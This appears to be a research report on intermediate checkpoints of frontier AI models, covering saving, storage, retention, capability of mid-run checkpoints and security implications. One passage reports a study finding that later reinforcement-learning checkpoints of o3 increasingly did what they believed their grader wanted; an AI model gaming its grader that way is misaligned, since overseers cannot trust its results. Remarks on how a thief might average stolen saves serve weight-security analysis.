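# Intermediate checkpoints of frontier AI models and how their handling compares with that of released weights

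## What a checkpoint is and how one training run produces many models

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model at some point in its training. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, save checkpoints throughout a training run, which lasts weeks or months. The public gets at most one or two of them. Every checkpoint other than the one that goes into service is an intermediate checkpoint. Many are kept only so that training can resume after a crash. But some go to testers, staff or researchers well before the release, and the later ones can be nearly as capable as the final version. How a developer handles intermediate checkpoints therefore matters for much the same reasons as how it handles the final version.

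### What is in the file

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between them has a number that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, explains that training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model makes fewer mistakes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of a Californian law on frontier models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

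Whoever holds the weights can run the model, given enough computing power and the code that describes the network's shape. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, puts it in practical terms: to use a model, the learned parameters are all one needs to save. Picking up training where it stopped takes more, because the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight, has a memory of its own. A common optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g$ is the latest gradient (how steeply the error changes as that weight changes), the averages are

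$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

and the optimizer moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained parts of a small open model named OLMo 2, gives typical settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so each new gradient makes up a tenth of $m$ and its square a twentieth of $v$. These averages are the main part of the optimizer state. A run that restarts without them has to build them up again from nothing. Two extra numbers per weight also account for Inkawhich's rule of thumb that a resumable checkpoint is often two to three times as large as the model alone.

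Developers save checkpoints at intervals because large runs fail often. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours, or about 460 in total, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software. After a failure, the system reloads the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since, whereas without one it would have to restart from random weights. Saving also takes time. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts the overhead at 12% of total training time in large runs and up to 43% in bad cases, so engineers choose an interval that balances lost work against time spent writing files. They usually measure the interval in steps, where one step is one update of all the weights.

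### One run, from first step to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are made. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of them, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. That is small by frontier standards, but the training stages come in broadly the same order as for frontier models.

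In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from a very large body of text. For the 32-billion-weight model, this took about 44 days, including crashes and restarts, and used 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Ai2 had planned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped early. The developer therefore partly chooses when pre-training ends. Many developers finish it with a cooldown, a short phase in which they lower the learning rate and performance rises.

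Next came mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase that is shorter than pre-training and uses more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and written instructions. The single series of checkpoints split at this stage, because Ai2 did the mid-training of the 32-billion-weight model twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens each time. It then merged models and tested the results before choosing a checkpoint. Merging typically means averaging the weights of several models, number by number, which gives a complete, usable model that no training step produced. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that Ai2 made the final version of another of its models this way, a process its developers call "souping".

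After one more day of training on long documents, Ai2 had its base model. A base model has gone through pre-training but not post-training, and it normally has no trained refusals.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, and produces many more versions of it. Ai2 began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. It tried four learning rates at once, which gave four candidate models, and spent about twelve hours evaluating, merging and confirming a choice. Preference tuning followed, using pairs of better and worse answers and again several learning rates. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or desirable outputs. Ai2 also trained separate types of model: "Think" models that reason at length, "Instruct" models that answer directly, and research models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.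 Ettinger and colleagues list nine named descendants of the smaller base model, which has 7 billion weights.

After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights whose developers released a routine periodic save from step 5,161, although training went on to step 5,184. Nothing in such a file marks it as final. The final weights are whichever version the developer approves for release, even if it was saved only as a recovery copy.

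Companies that keep their weights private also produce several models from one training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with that model, mentions "snapshots" taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. A snapshot here is a checkpoint that the developer has picked out to test or use, often as a candidate for release. A helpful-only version follows instructions that the released model would refuse, and developers keep it mainly for testing, since a refusal can hide an ability. Outside testers may get either kind. For two later models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that external evaluators tested iterations with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both.

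Two products can have the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that block risky exchanges. A thief who copied the weights from either product could run them without these classifiers.

### Which copies work as they stand

Someone can load almost any checkpoint in this sequence and generate text with it. Most of the exceptions come from how checkpoints are saved. A large run may save a checkpoint in many pieces, one for each group of machines, and the developer has to combine them before ordinary software can read the model. Some systems save only some of the network's layers at a time, so a single save is not a working model. *LLMTailor* describes a tool that assembles a complete checkpoint, including the optimizer state,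 from several of these partial saves.

A checkpoint's performance depends on where in the training schedule it was saved. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on a complete schedule of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The mid-run checkpoints consistently did worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning, probably mostly because the longer run's learning rate had not yet come down. If so, the holder of a mid-run checkpoint could improve its performance with a cooldown, which means training it further while lowering the learning rate.

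A base model needs a different kind of work, fine-tuning, to become a dependable assistant. It already continues a text fluently, and it may follow some requests if mid-training included instructions, as with Olmo 3. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the training before it. On Ettinger and colleagues' figures, pre-training used roughly 980,000 GPU-hours, and one of the four fine-tuning runs used about 9,200, or about 1% of that. This leaves out the work of writing and collecting the examples, which Ai2 has published for anyone to use. The optimizer state also doesn't matter much at this point. In the OLMo 2 recipe that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* sets out, mid-training starts from the last pre-training checkpoint "with optimizer state", while each later stage simply starts from the previous stage's finished model.

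Candidate snapshots, helpful-only versions and the final weights have all been through post-training, so they are useful without further training. The developer has also left refusals out of the helpful-only versions, so a misuser would not have to remove them.

### Why developers keep them

Most checkpoints are saved so that training can resume after a failure. Each is usually needed for this only briefly, until a later one is complete and readable. Occasionally, a problem goes unnoticed and training has to resume from an older checkpoint.

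Developers keep checkpoints longer when they need to choose among them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. They can pick the best version only if they still have the others. They may also use checkpoints for further work. *DataStates-LLM* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, transfer to new tasks and the merging of states from different points of a run among the uses that depend on frequent saving. The reason for keeping a particular checkpoint can change during training. While the 5-billion-weight ancestor of the model in *Reversible Foundations* was still training towards step 101,000, its developers used the checkpoint from step 88,981 to work out how to enlarge the network.

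Ai2 published 267 checkpoints of the model examined in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, and other open projects also publish checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of one from every major training stage, so that others can reproduce and audit the work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also releases checkpoints, but asks downloaders to accept a use policy first.

Frontier companies also study their own intermediate checkpoints, mostly internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. It found that, on some tasks, later checkpoints tended more strongly to do what they believed their grader wanted. The paper appeared more than a year after OpenAI released o3. At regular intervals during the post-training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked intermediate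 checkpoints the same 41 questions about how they regarded their own situation. The answers settled early and then stayed stable. Researchers could not have found either pattern from the final weights alone.

### Two meanings of "unreleased"

An unreleased model may be an intermediate stage of a training run that is still going on, or a finished model that the developer withholds because it thinks the model is too dangerous, too expensive to serve or not worth selling. Claude Mythos Preview was still in training when Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. By 7 April Anthropic had a final snapshot, which it offered to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity but did not release generally.

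Sources often don't distinguish unfinished models from finished ones that the developer has withheld. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits "an unreleased, experimental model from OpenAI" with solving problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. That phrase doesn't make clear whether the model was a step towards a product or a finished experiment. The difference matters for testing, because an unfinished model may change within a week and its test results may not hold for its successor. A withheld model stays the same, so the developer can examine it at leisure.

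SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure "unreleased model weights", but AGORA's copy of the law doesn't define "unreleased". Taken literally, the phrase covers periodic saves, candidate snapshots and withheld models, but also the weights of Fable 5.1, a model the public can pay to use but not download. The most workable reading is this broad one, in which unreleased weights are any weights not publicly available for download. "Deployment" is also used inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to a company's own use of a model as well as to customers' use, while SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. "Internal use" is the clearer name for use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether before a release or without one.

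### Five points of comparison

Final weights do not all get the same treatment either. Once a developer has put them on the internet, there is nothing left to steal, so on theft the useful comparison is with the final weights of closed models. With that allowance, the handling of an intermediate checkpoint can differ from that of final weights on five points:

- Access is who can run the model, and who can copy the weights themselves.
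- Retention is how long the developer keeps a copy, and whether it then deletes it or puts it in an archive.
- Security is the set of measures that prevent outsiders and insiders from stealing or altering the weights.
- Capability review is testing what a model can do and tends to do, in order to decide whether a particular use of it is acceptable.
- Accountability is who has to answer for decisions about a copy, and to whom, if something goes wrong.

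## Engineering records of how many copies exist and where they are kept

Most of the published evidence on retention comes from engineering papers on how to keep long training runs going. These papers include details of save intervals, file sizes and storage systems, but give much less information about which copies still exist a year later.

### How often developers save

The interval depends mainly on how often the hardware fails. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 480 GPUs. Over 55 days in late 2025 Lablup counted 523 saves, and for most of that time they came 2 hours and 13 minutes apart. Lablup compares this with a standard estimate of the best interval, the Young/Daly formula:

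$$T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

Here $\delta$ is the time one save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. With a save of 18 seconds and a failure every 56.2 hours, $T$ is 45 minutes, so Solar Open's developers saved about a third as often as they would have under the formula. They lost about an hour of training at each of the 23 abnormal stops in the period.

Larger clusters fail more often, so they need to save checkpoints more often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that a system of one million GPUs would have a failure every 3 minutes, compared with roughly every 3 hours for a cluster the size of Llama 3's. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, calculates that 100,000 accelerators would need 967 checkpoints a day, or one every minute and a half. DeepSeek typically saved a checkpoint every 5 minutes in 2024, according to *Fire-Flyer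 AI-HPC* (2024). Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), a customer story, says OpenAI saves them "every several minutes".

Not every save reaches lasting storage. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs, about 2,100 per run, on systems sold by VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. The traffic suggested that developers save often to drives inside the training machines and copy to shared storage less often, just often enough to protect against the rare loss of a whole machine. In one run of an 800-billion-weight model, a copy arrived in shared storage every 40 minutes. VAST can't observe the training machines, so the more frequent local saves are a plausible inference.

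### The size of one save

Take a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 810 GB. The optimizer state adds 12 bytes per weight: 4 for each of AdamW's two running averages, and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight itself. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, a paper on the checkpointing system of the Chinese company ByteDance, list all three among the things a save contains. The total is

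$$405 \times 10^9 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bytes} \approx 5.7\ \text{TB}$$

This is seven times the size of the weights alone. Inkawhich's rule of two to three times applies to models whose numbers are all stored at the same precision, but large runs often store the working weights at lower precision than the optimizer's numbers.

Other figures are close to 14 bytes per weight. Lockwood assumes exactly 14. OpenSFS (2026), a file-system group, lists a checkpoint of 5.29 TB for the 405-billion-weight model in MLPerf Storage, a benchmark for storage systems. Solar Open's checkpoints are about 1.3 TB each, or 12.7 bytes per weight. The optimizer state therefore takes up most of the space in a stored checkpoint.

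### The path of one save

A save starts in GPU memory, where the model is in pieces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta split each layer of its largest model across 8 GPUs and the sequence of layers across 16 such groups, so 128 GPUs together held one copy of the weights. Meta's 16,384 GPUs held 128 of these copies, which processed different data in parallel during training. Each GPU held about 6 GB of weights, and no single eight-GPU machine could have run the model.

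Checkpoint data next goes to the ordinary memory of the same machine. In the Solar Open run, each machine copied its part of the model and optimizer state into a buffer there, so that the GPUs could resume work during the slower transfer to storage. Of the 60 machines, 48 wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 about 2 GB. At this point the cluster holds a complete copy, split across its machines.

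Some systems also copy each piece of a checkpoint to a neighbouring machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes one that makes these copies during idle moments in each training step. Operators might remove a group of machines together after a fault, so the system keeps each backup outside the original's group to avoid losing both at once. *TierCheck* (2026) combines infrequent full saves with frequent smaller ones, which record only what has changed and can't be used without the full save they build on.

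The cluster's shared storage is the first place where one user account can read a complete copy. In ByteDance's system, each training process writes one file for its part of the model, another for the optimizer state and a third for other settings. A single index file records where every piece belongs. The largest run that Wan and colleagues report used 8,960 GPUs, which makes nearly 27,000 files. Anyone with access to the folder and the loading software can rebuild the model from these files, and can leave out the optimizer state because the weights are stored separately.

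A saved checkpoint may go from shared storage, or directly from the training machines, to remote object storage, a cloud service that holds very large numbers of files. Vallery and Devaraju (2024), in *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage*, summarise OpenAI's arrangement as "write local, drain to Blob", where Blob is Microsoft's object storage service. Microsoft also describes OpenAI copying data between regions to wherever GPUs are free, but doesn't specify whether that data includes checkpoints.

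A checkpoint must also be converted to a standard format before ordinary software can use it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes converting intermediate checkpoints of a small Tamil model during the run, confirming on one of them that its outputs matched those of the training software, and evaluating the converted checkpoints on separate machines. Conversion creates a new file and leaves the original in place. ByteDance's engineers used to create such duplicates routinely, by running scripts that rewrote a checkpoint for each new arrangement of GPUs and uploaded the result. The company's newer system rearranges the pieces of a checkpoint while loading them, which removes this source of extra copies.

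### Copies outside the saved files

Reinforcement learning creates copies of the weights that would not appear in a count of saved checkpoints. The model must generate many answers for scoring, usually on a separate group of machines that run the latest weights. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by the coding company Poolside, describes a fleet in which every unit runs a full copy of the model. The training GPUs send new weights directly to the fleet's GPUs without writing them to storage. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a similar system from the Chinese developer Moonshot that updates a trillion-weight model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds.

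Cursor, another coding company, sent its weights outside its own training cluster. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it uploaded an update to a shared storage folder on Amazon's cloud after every training step. Each update contained only the differences from the previous version, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Fireworks AI, a partner company, ran machines in the United States and Europe that downloaded the updates and rebuilt the full model. Complete intermediate versions were therefore running at a second company, on two continents, during training. If Cursor keeps every update, it can also reconstruct the model as it stood after any step, using far less storage than a series of full checkpoints would need.

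### Which saves developers delete

Suppose Meta had saved its 405-billion-weight model once an hour for 54 days, the length of the period for which it reported failures. If it deleted none, it would have 1,296 saves totaling about 7.3 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes). That is about 3% of the 240 PB capacity of Meta's storage system for Llama 3 pre-training, so lack of space alone would not force a company of that size to delete any saves.

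Training software nevertheless tends to come with a deletion rule. ServiceNow's *TrainingCheckpointConfig*, a page of documentation for its training library, sets the default at the latest five saves and lets users exempt every *n*th one from deletion. AMD's *Checkpoint management* gives a default of the latest ten for TorchTitan, another training library. A tool for reinforcement learning, documented in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.checkpoint*, can instead keep the few checkpoints with the best scores, along with the latest. Rules like these shrink the hourly series a great deal:

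| Rule | Saves left at the end | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 1,296 | 7.3 PB |
| Keep the latest 5 and every 24th (one a day) | 59 | 335 TB |
| The same, with the optimizer state removed from the daily ones | 59 | 72 TB |
| Keep the latest 10 | 10 | 57 TB |
| Keep only the last | 1 | 5.7 TB |

In the third row, a working version of the model from every day of the run is kept in less than 1% of the space of the full series. The five resumable saves account for 28 of the 72 TB. Once a deletion rule applies, the save interval has almost no effect on how many checkpoints remain. A developer saving every 5 minutes would write 15,552 checkpoints in 54 days, or 88 PB, but would end with only 59 if it kept the latest five and one a day. OpenAI's interval of a few minutes is therefore a poor guide to how many checkpoints it has. For a developer that follows security advice to hold fewer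 copies, the deletion rule matters much more than the save interval.

Actual practice also varies widely. Wan and colleagues write that at ByteDance "all checkpoint files must be preserved for traceability". Evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and demand then drops unless something goes wrong in training. Once a file passes a set age, the system moves it from fast solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks but keeps its address the same, so an old checkpoint is as easy to find as a new one but slower to load. In April 2026, Marin, an open project that trains language models, changed its default to keep only the final checkpoint, apart from temporary ones for resuming training, although users can still choose to keep more (Helw150, 2026, *Make default checkpoint retention conservative*).

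Solar Open's developers seem to have kept some but not all of their checkpoints. The 523 checkpoints they saved add up to about 680 TB, but stored data grew by only about 510 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. They probably deleted some checkpoints or other files, unless the storage system compressed the data.

A developer must have kept at least as many checkpoints as it published. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that Ai2 released a checkpoint of its 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model about every 4 billion tokens, or roughly 1,400 over pre-training. For Apertus-8B, a similar open model, the interval was 210 billion tokens, or about 70 checkpoints over 15 trillion.

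Vallery and Devaraju mention retention policies at OpenAI that depend on when someone last changed or opened a file, but they don't give the retention periods. Under a rule based on last opening, a checkpoint that a test job or a researcher keeps loading never becomes old enough to delete.

A saved checkpoint is also less useful if nobody can tell what it is. The copying program for *Agaram 2.5B* fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours, and a second process archived one every 10,000 steps. Until the end of the main training stage, neither process copied the step-by-step measurements or the logs, so the only copy of those records was on a rented machine. The developers noticed and copied them by hand. *Reversible Foundations* confirmed which files it had released for three of its models by comparing file sizes with the published number of weights. This check can reveal a mix-up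 between models of different sizes, but not between steps of the same run, because every checkpoint of a given model is the same size. A legal duty to register copies would need a more exact check.

### What reads the checkpoints

Restarting training after an interruption is the best-known use of checkpoints, and most restarts are automatic. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54 days of training needed significant manual work. Researchers also return to earlier checkpoints on purpose. Microsoft describes OpenAI doing this, then changing some settings, training forward again and evaluating the outcome.

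Checkpoints can be loaded more often for other uses than for restarts. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs over six months. They found 1,870 cases of resumed pre-training, 13,080 of moving to another training stage and 19,844 of evaluation, or more than a hundred evaluation loads a day. The count understates the share of restarts because it leaves out those on an unchanged arrangement, and the platform also trains image and video models.

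Cursor automatically evaluates intermediate checkpoints in nearly the same setting as its released model. For each training step the company wants to test, its system reserves GPUs, copies the checkpoint to them from another region and runs it behind a fixed version of the production software. The checkpoint receives test tasks instead of requests from users.

Post-training uses checkpoints as starting points and as sources of data. Meta trained both Llama 3's reward model, which scores answers, and its chat models from pre-trained checkpoints. Post-training took six rounds, and the best checkpoint so far, or the best for a particular skill, usually generated candidate answers for the next round. Human annotators held conversations with several of these intermediate models and compared their replies, which required access to the models' answers but not to their weights. Meta also made the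 final pre-trained model by averaging checkpoints from the last phase of pre-training, which required keeping several earlier versions.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of one or more "teachers". *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a final training stage with more than 40 teachers, and notes that the best teacher for a subject may come from a different stage of development. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the system keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage and loads each when needed. A checkpoint that was not good enough overall to release can therefore remain in use because it is the best at one subject. Some checkpoints are also used to build later models. The 120-billion-weight model in *Reversible Foundations* was developed from one with 2 billion weights through two intermediate sizes, with each model built from a trained checkpoint of the one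 before.

Researchers need older checkpoints from across training more than they need the latest one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used checkpoints from 17 stages of Olmo 3's training and 15 of Apertus's, spaced more closely early in training, when its authors expected the most change. A rule that kept only the ten latest checkpoints would have deleted nearly all of them.

### What this implies for closed developers

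Closed developers publish little about retention. The fullest accounts of OpenAI's storage come from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI the service and writes mostly about speed and capacity. Microsoft says that OpenAI controls access to its stored data by role and encrypts the data twice. Microsoft's *Azure Storage innovations unlocking the future of data* (2025) adds that OpenAI trains and serves its models on the same storage service. Intermediate checkpoints and final weights may therefore be stored in the same system, though their permissions could be quite different.

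Closed training runs almost certainly share some features with open ones, because those features follow from the size of the models and the failure rate of the hardware. A closed developer with tens of thousands of GPUs has to save often and in pieces. It will normally have complete copies in shared storage, and automated jobs with permission to read them. Model size and hardware failures don't determine how long it keeps a checkpoint, however. ByteDance keeps every checkpoint and Marin keeps one by default, and both can train models successfully. Without a statement from the company, an outsider can't tell whether a closed model has ten surviving intermediate checkpoints or several thousand.

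## Experiments on the abilities and behaviour of models saved during training

The harm someone could do with a stolen or misused checkpoint depends largely on how much of the final model's ability it already has. Researchers can measure this directly for small open models, because some developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. For frontier models, they have to rely on only a few published experiments and on formulas that predict how performance improves with more training.

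### Predicted loss halfway through a run

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs. It predicts the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ weights after $D$ tokens of training, and researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model from the same project:

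$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. For a model with 405 billion weights, the second term is about 0.046. After 7.8 trillion tokens, the third is 0.101 and the predicted loss is 1.837. After 15.6 trillion, about what Meta used for the largest Llama 3, the third is 0.083 and the predicted loss is 1.819. The second half of pre-training takes as much compute as the first but lowers the predicted loss by only 1%, or by 12% if the 1.69 is excluded.

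These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula from the data in the original charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the published numbers enough to bias the predictions. How they had counted weights was also in doubt, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this makes little difference to the main results. The formula also describes models that have completed their learning-rate schedule. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run has not, so it will probably be more than 1% behind the finished model.

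Two checkpoints with similar loss can also differ greatly in a particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from hopeless to nearly perfect at sums, with its loss on those tokens falling from 5 to 0. This lowers its average loss by only 0.005, less than a third of the difference between the two halves of the run above.

### When skills appear

Pythia, a family of small models from 2023, has published checkpoints from the first step of training to the last. The first OLMo models followed in 2024 with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. *OLMo* (2024) states that the aim was to encourage open research and save others from repeating expensive work.

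In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and a fourth open project, LLM360. The models have 410 million to 13 billion weights, and the team used about 20 checkpoints of each, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 need a single skill, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chain skills together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

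Copying appeared first. Simple changes to words, finding facts in a passage, logic and basic world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order), and chained tasks mostly appeared after the tasks they combine. Liu and colleagues could also predict a chained task's learning curve without testing it during training, using the model's internal representations of related tasks. This suggests that a developer could forecast roughly when a model will acquire a skill during training. But the order was consistent only when "appearing" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, and these tasks are much simpler than anything tested in a capability review.

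On harder tests, the largest gains can come after pre-training. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on how-to procedures taken from the web. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.74 a tenth of the way through pre-training, 8.84 at four-fifths and 10.43 at the end. Mid-training then raised its score to 22.29, and post-training to 27.36. The last pre-training checkpoint thus scored less than two-fifths as high as the final model, though some of the later gain may come from answering in the expected form rather than from greater ability.

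Ettinger and colleagues report a similar jump for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model:

| Point in training | Tokens so far | Maths | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
| After mid-training | 6.0 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| After training on long documents | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |

The science score, which depends heavily on knowledge, was close to its final level by the end of pre-training. The maths score more than doubled with under 2% more tokens. The low maths score at 5.9 trillion tokens was therefore a poor guide to how well the checkpoint could soon have performed if someone had trained it further on suitable data. This complicates any rule that depends on a checkpoint's current ability, such as a legal exemption for models weaker than those anyone can already download.

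A checkpoint's abilities also depend on the model's size. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 12.29 on the how-to test at step 72,000, probably about a tenth of the way through its pre-training. This was higher than the 7-billion-weight model's score at the end of pre-training. An early checkpoint of a very large model may be more capable than a smaller model that its developer considers finished.

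### What a cooldown or merging adds

Merging averages the weights of several checkpoints and can substitute for a cooldown. It needs almost no data or computing power, while mid-training needs good data and a fair amount of computing power.

The reason is easiest to see with a simple average. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at some point in training, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$ the next $n$ checkpoints, and $u_i$ the change in the weights between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$. Then

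$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\theta_k = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n-i+1}{n}\,u_i$$

In an average of four checkpoints, the first change counts in full, the second at three-quarters, the third at a half and the fourth at a quarter. A learning rate that fell steadily over the same period would shrink the changes in roughly the same way, but not exactly, because in a real cooldown each smaller change would also affect the ones after it. *WSM* (2025) derives checkpoint weights that imitate different cooldown schedules.

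*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared merging checkpoints with lowering the learning rate in a cooldown. Researchers split a training run into two branches and trained each on another 250 billion tokens, one with a constant learning rate and the other with a cooldown. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch performed about as well as the model that had the cooldown.

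*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA merged (averaged) recent checkpoints to better estimate the model's quality during the long constant phase of training. Single checkpoints gave noisy test results, and a separate cooldown for every test would have taken a lot of compute. The advantage of merging shrank during the real cooldown, which ran from 20 to 25 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA still chose a merge over a 500-billion-token window as the base model for post-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also found that merging helped at the end of a run, and a merge of all 13 checkpoints from the final phase ranked best among the merges.

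Merging works only for checkpoints that are fairly close together in training. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) evaluated merged pairs of checkpoints from Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, on an exam-style test. Merging the checkpoints from 1.98 and 2.2 trillion tokens gave a score of 56.65%, compared with 54.98% for the later one alone. But merging the 2.2-trillion checkpoint with one from 220 billion tokens gave 25.26%, hardly better than the early checkpoint's own 23.89%.

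Several neighbouring checkpoints can be more useful than the best single one. A thief who took a week of daily saves might get much of the benefit of a cooldown by averaging them, without any further training. Five saves made minutes apart would probably be less useful, because they cover too little training for their average to differ much from the last save.

There may be a similar shortcut in reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the gain in reasoning comes from one dominant direction of change in each block of weights, and that the model moves along it at a nearly steady rate. Extrapolating from an early stretch of training to the end kept over 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. The later published version covers 13 models and 10 training algorithms. If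 this also holds for frontier runs, someone with two early reinforcement-learning checkpoints could learn a good deal about the final weights. It might not, since frontier developers train for longer and on more varied tasks.

### When an earlier checkpoint is the better one to have

For someone who wants to fine-tune the model, an earlier checkpoint is sometimes more valuable than the latest one.

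Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after both were fine-tuned on example conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. Overall, it did about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

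These checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained very small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, each on its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. More pre-training therefore makes the base model better but also more fragile. Once fragility grows faster than ability, further pre-training leaves the fine-tuned model worse.

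Later studies broadly support the finding but differ on how general it is. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter training, also found that longer pre-training can make language models less stable under fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to the falling learning rate, which leaves the model at a "sharper" point, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that lowering the learning rate improves pre-training scores but harms later adaptation.

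Which explanation is right matters for frontier models. OLMo-1B started to become harder to adapt at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. Springer and colleagues didn't see this in the 7-billion-weight version up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. A 405-billion-weight model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens has had only 39 per weight. If the problem depends on the ratio of tokens to weights, the largest models are far below the level at which it appeared. If the cooldown causes it, any model that has had one could be harder to adapt, whatever its size, and the last checkpoint before the cooldown would be the better starting point.

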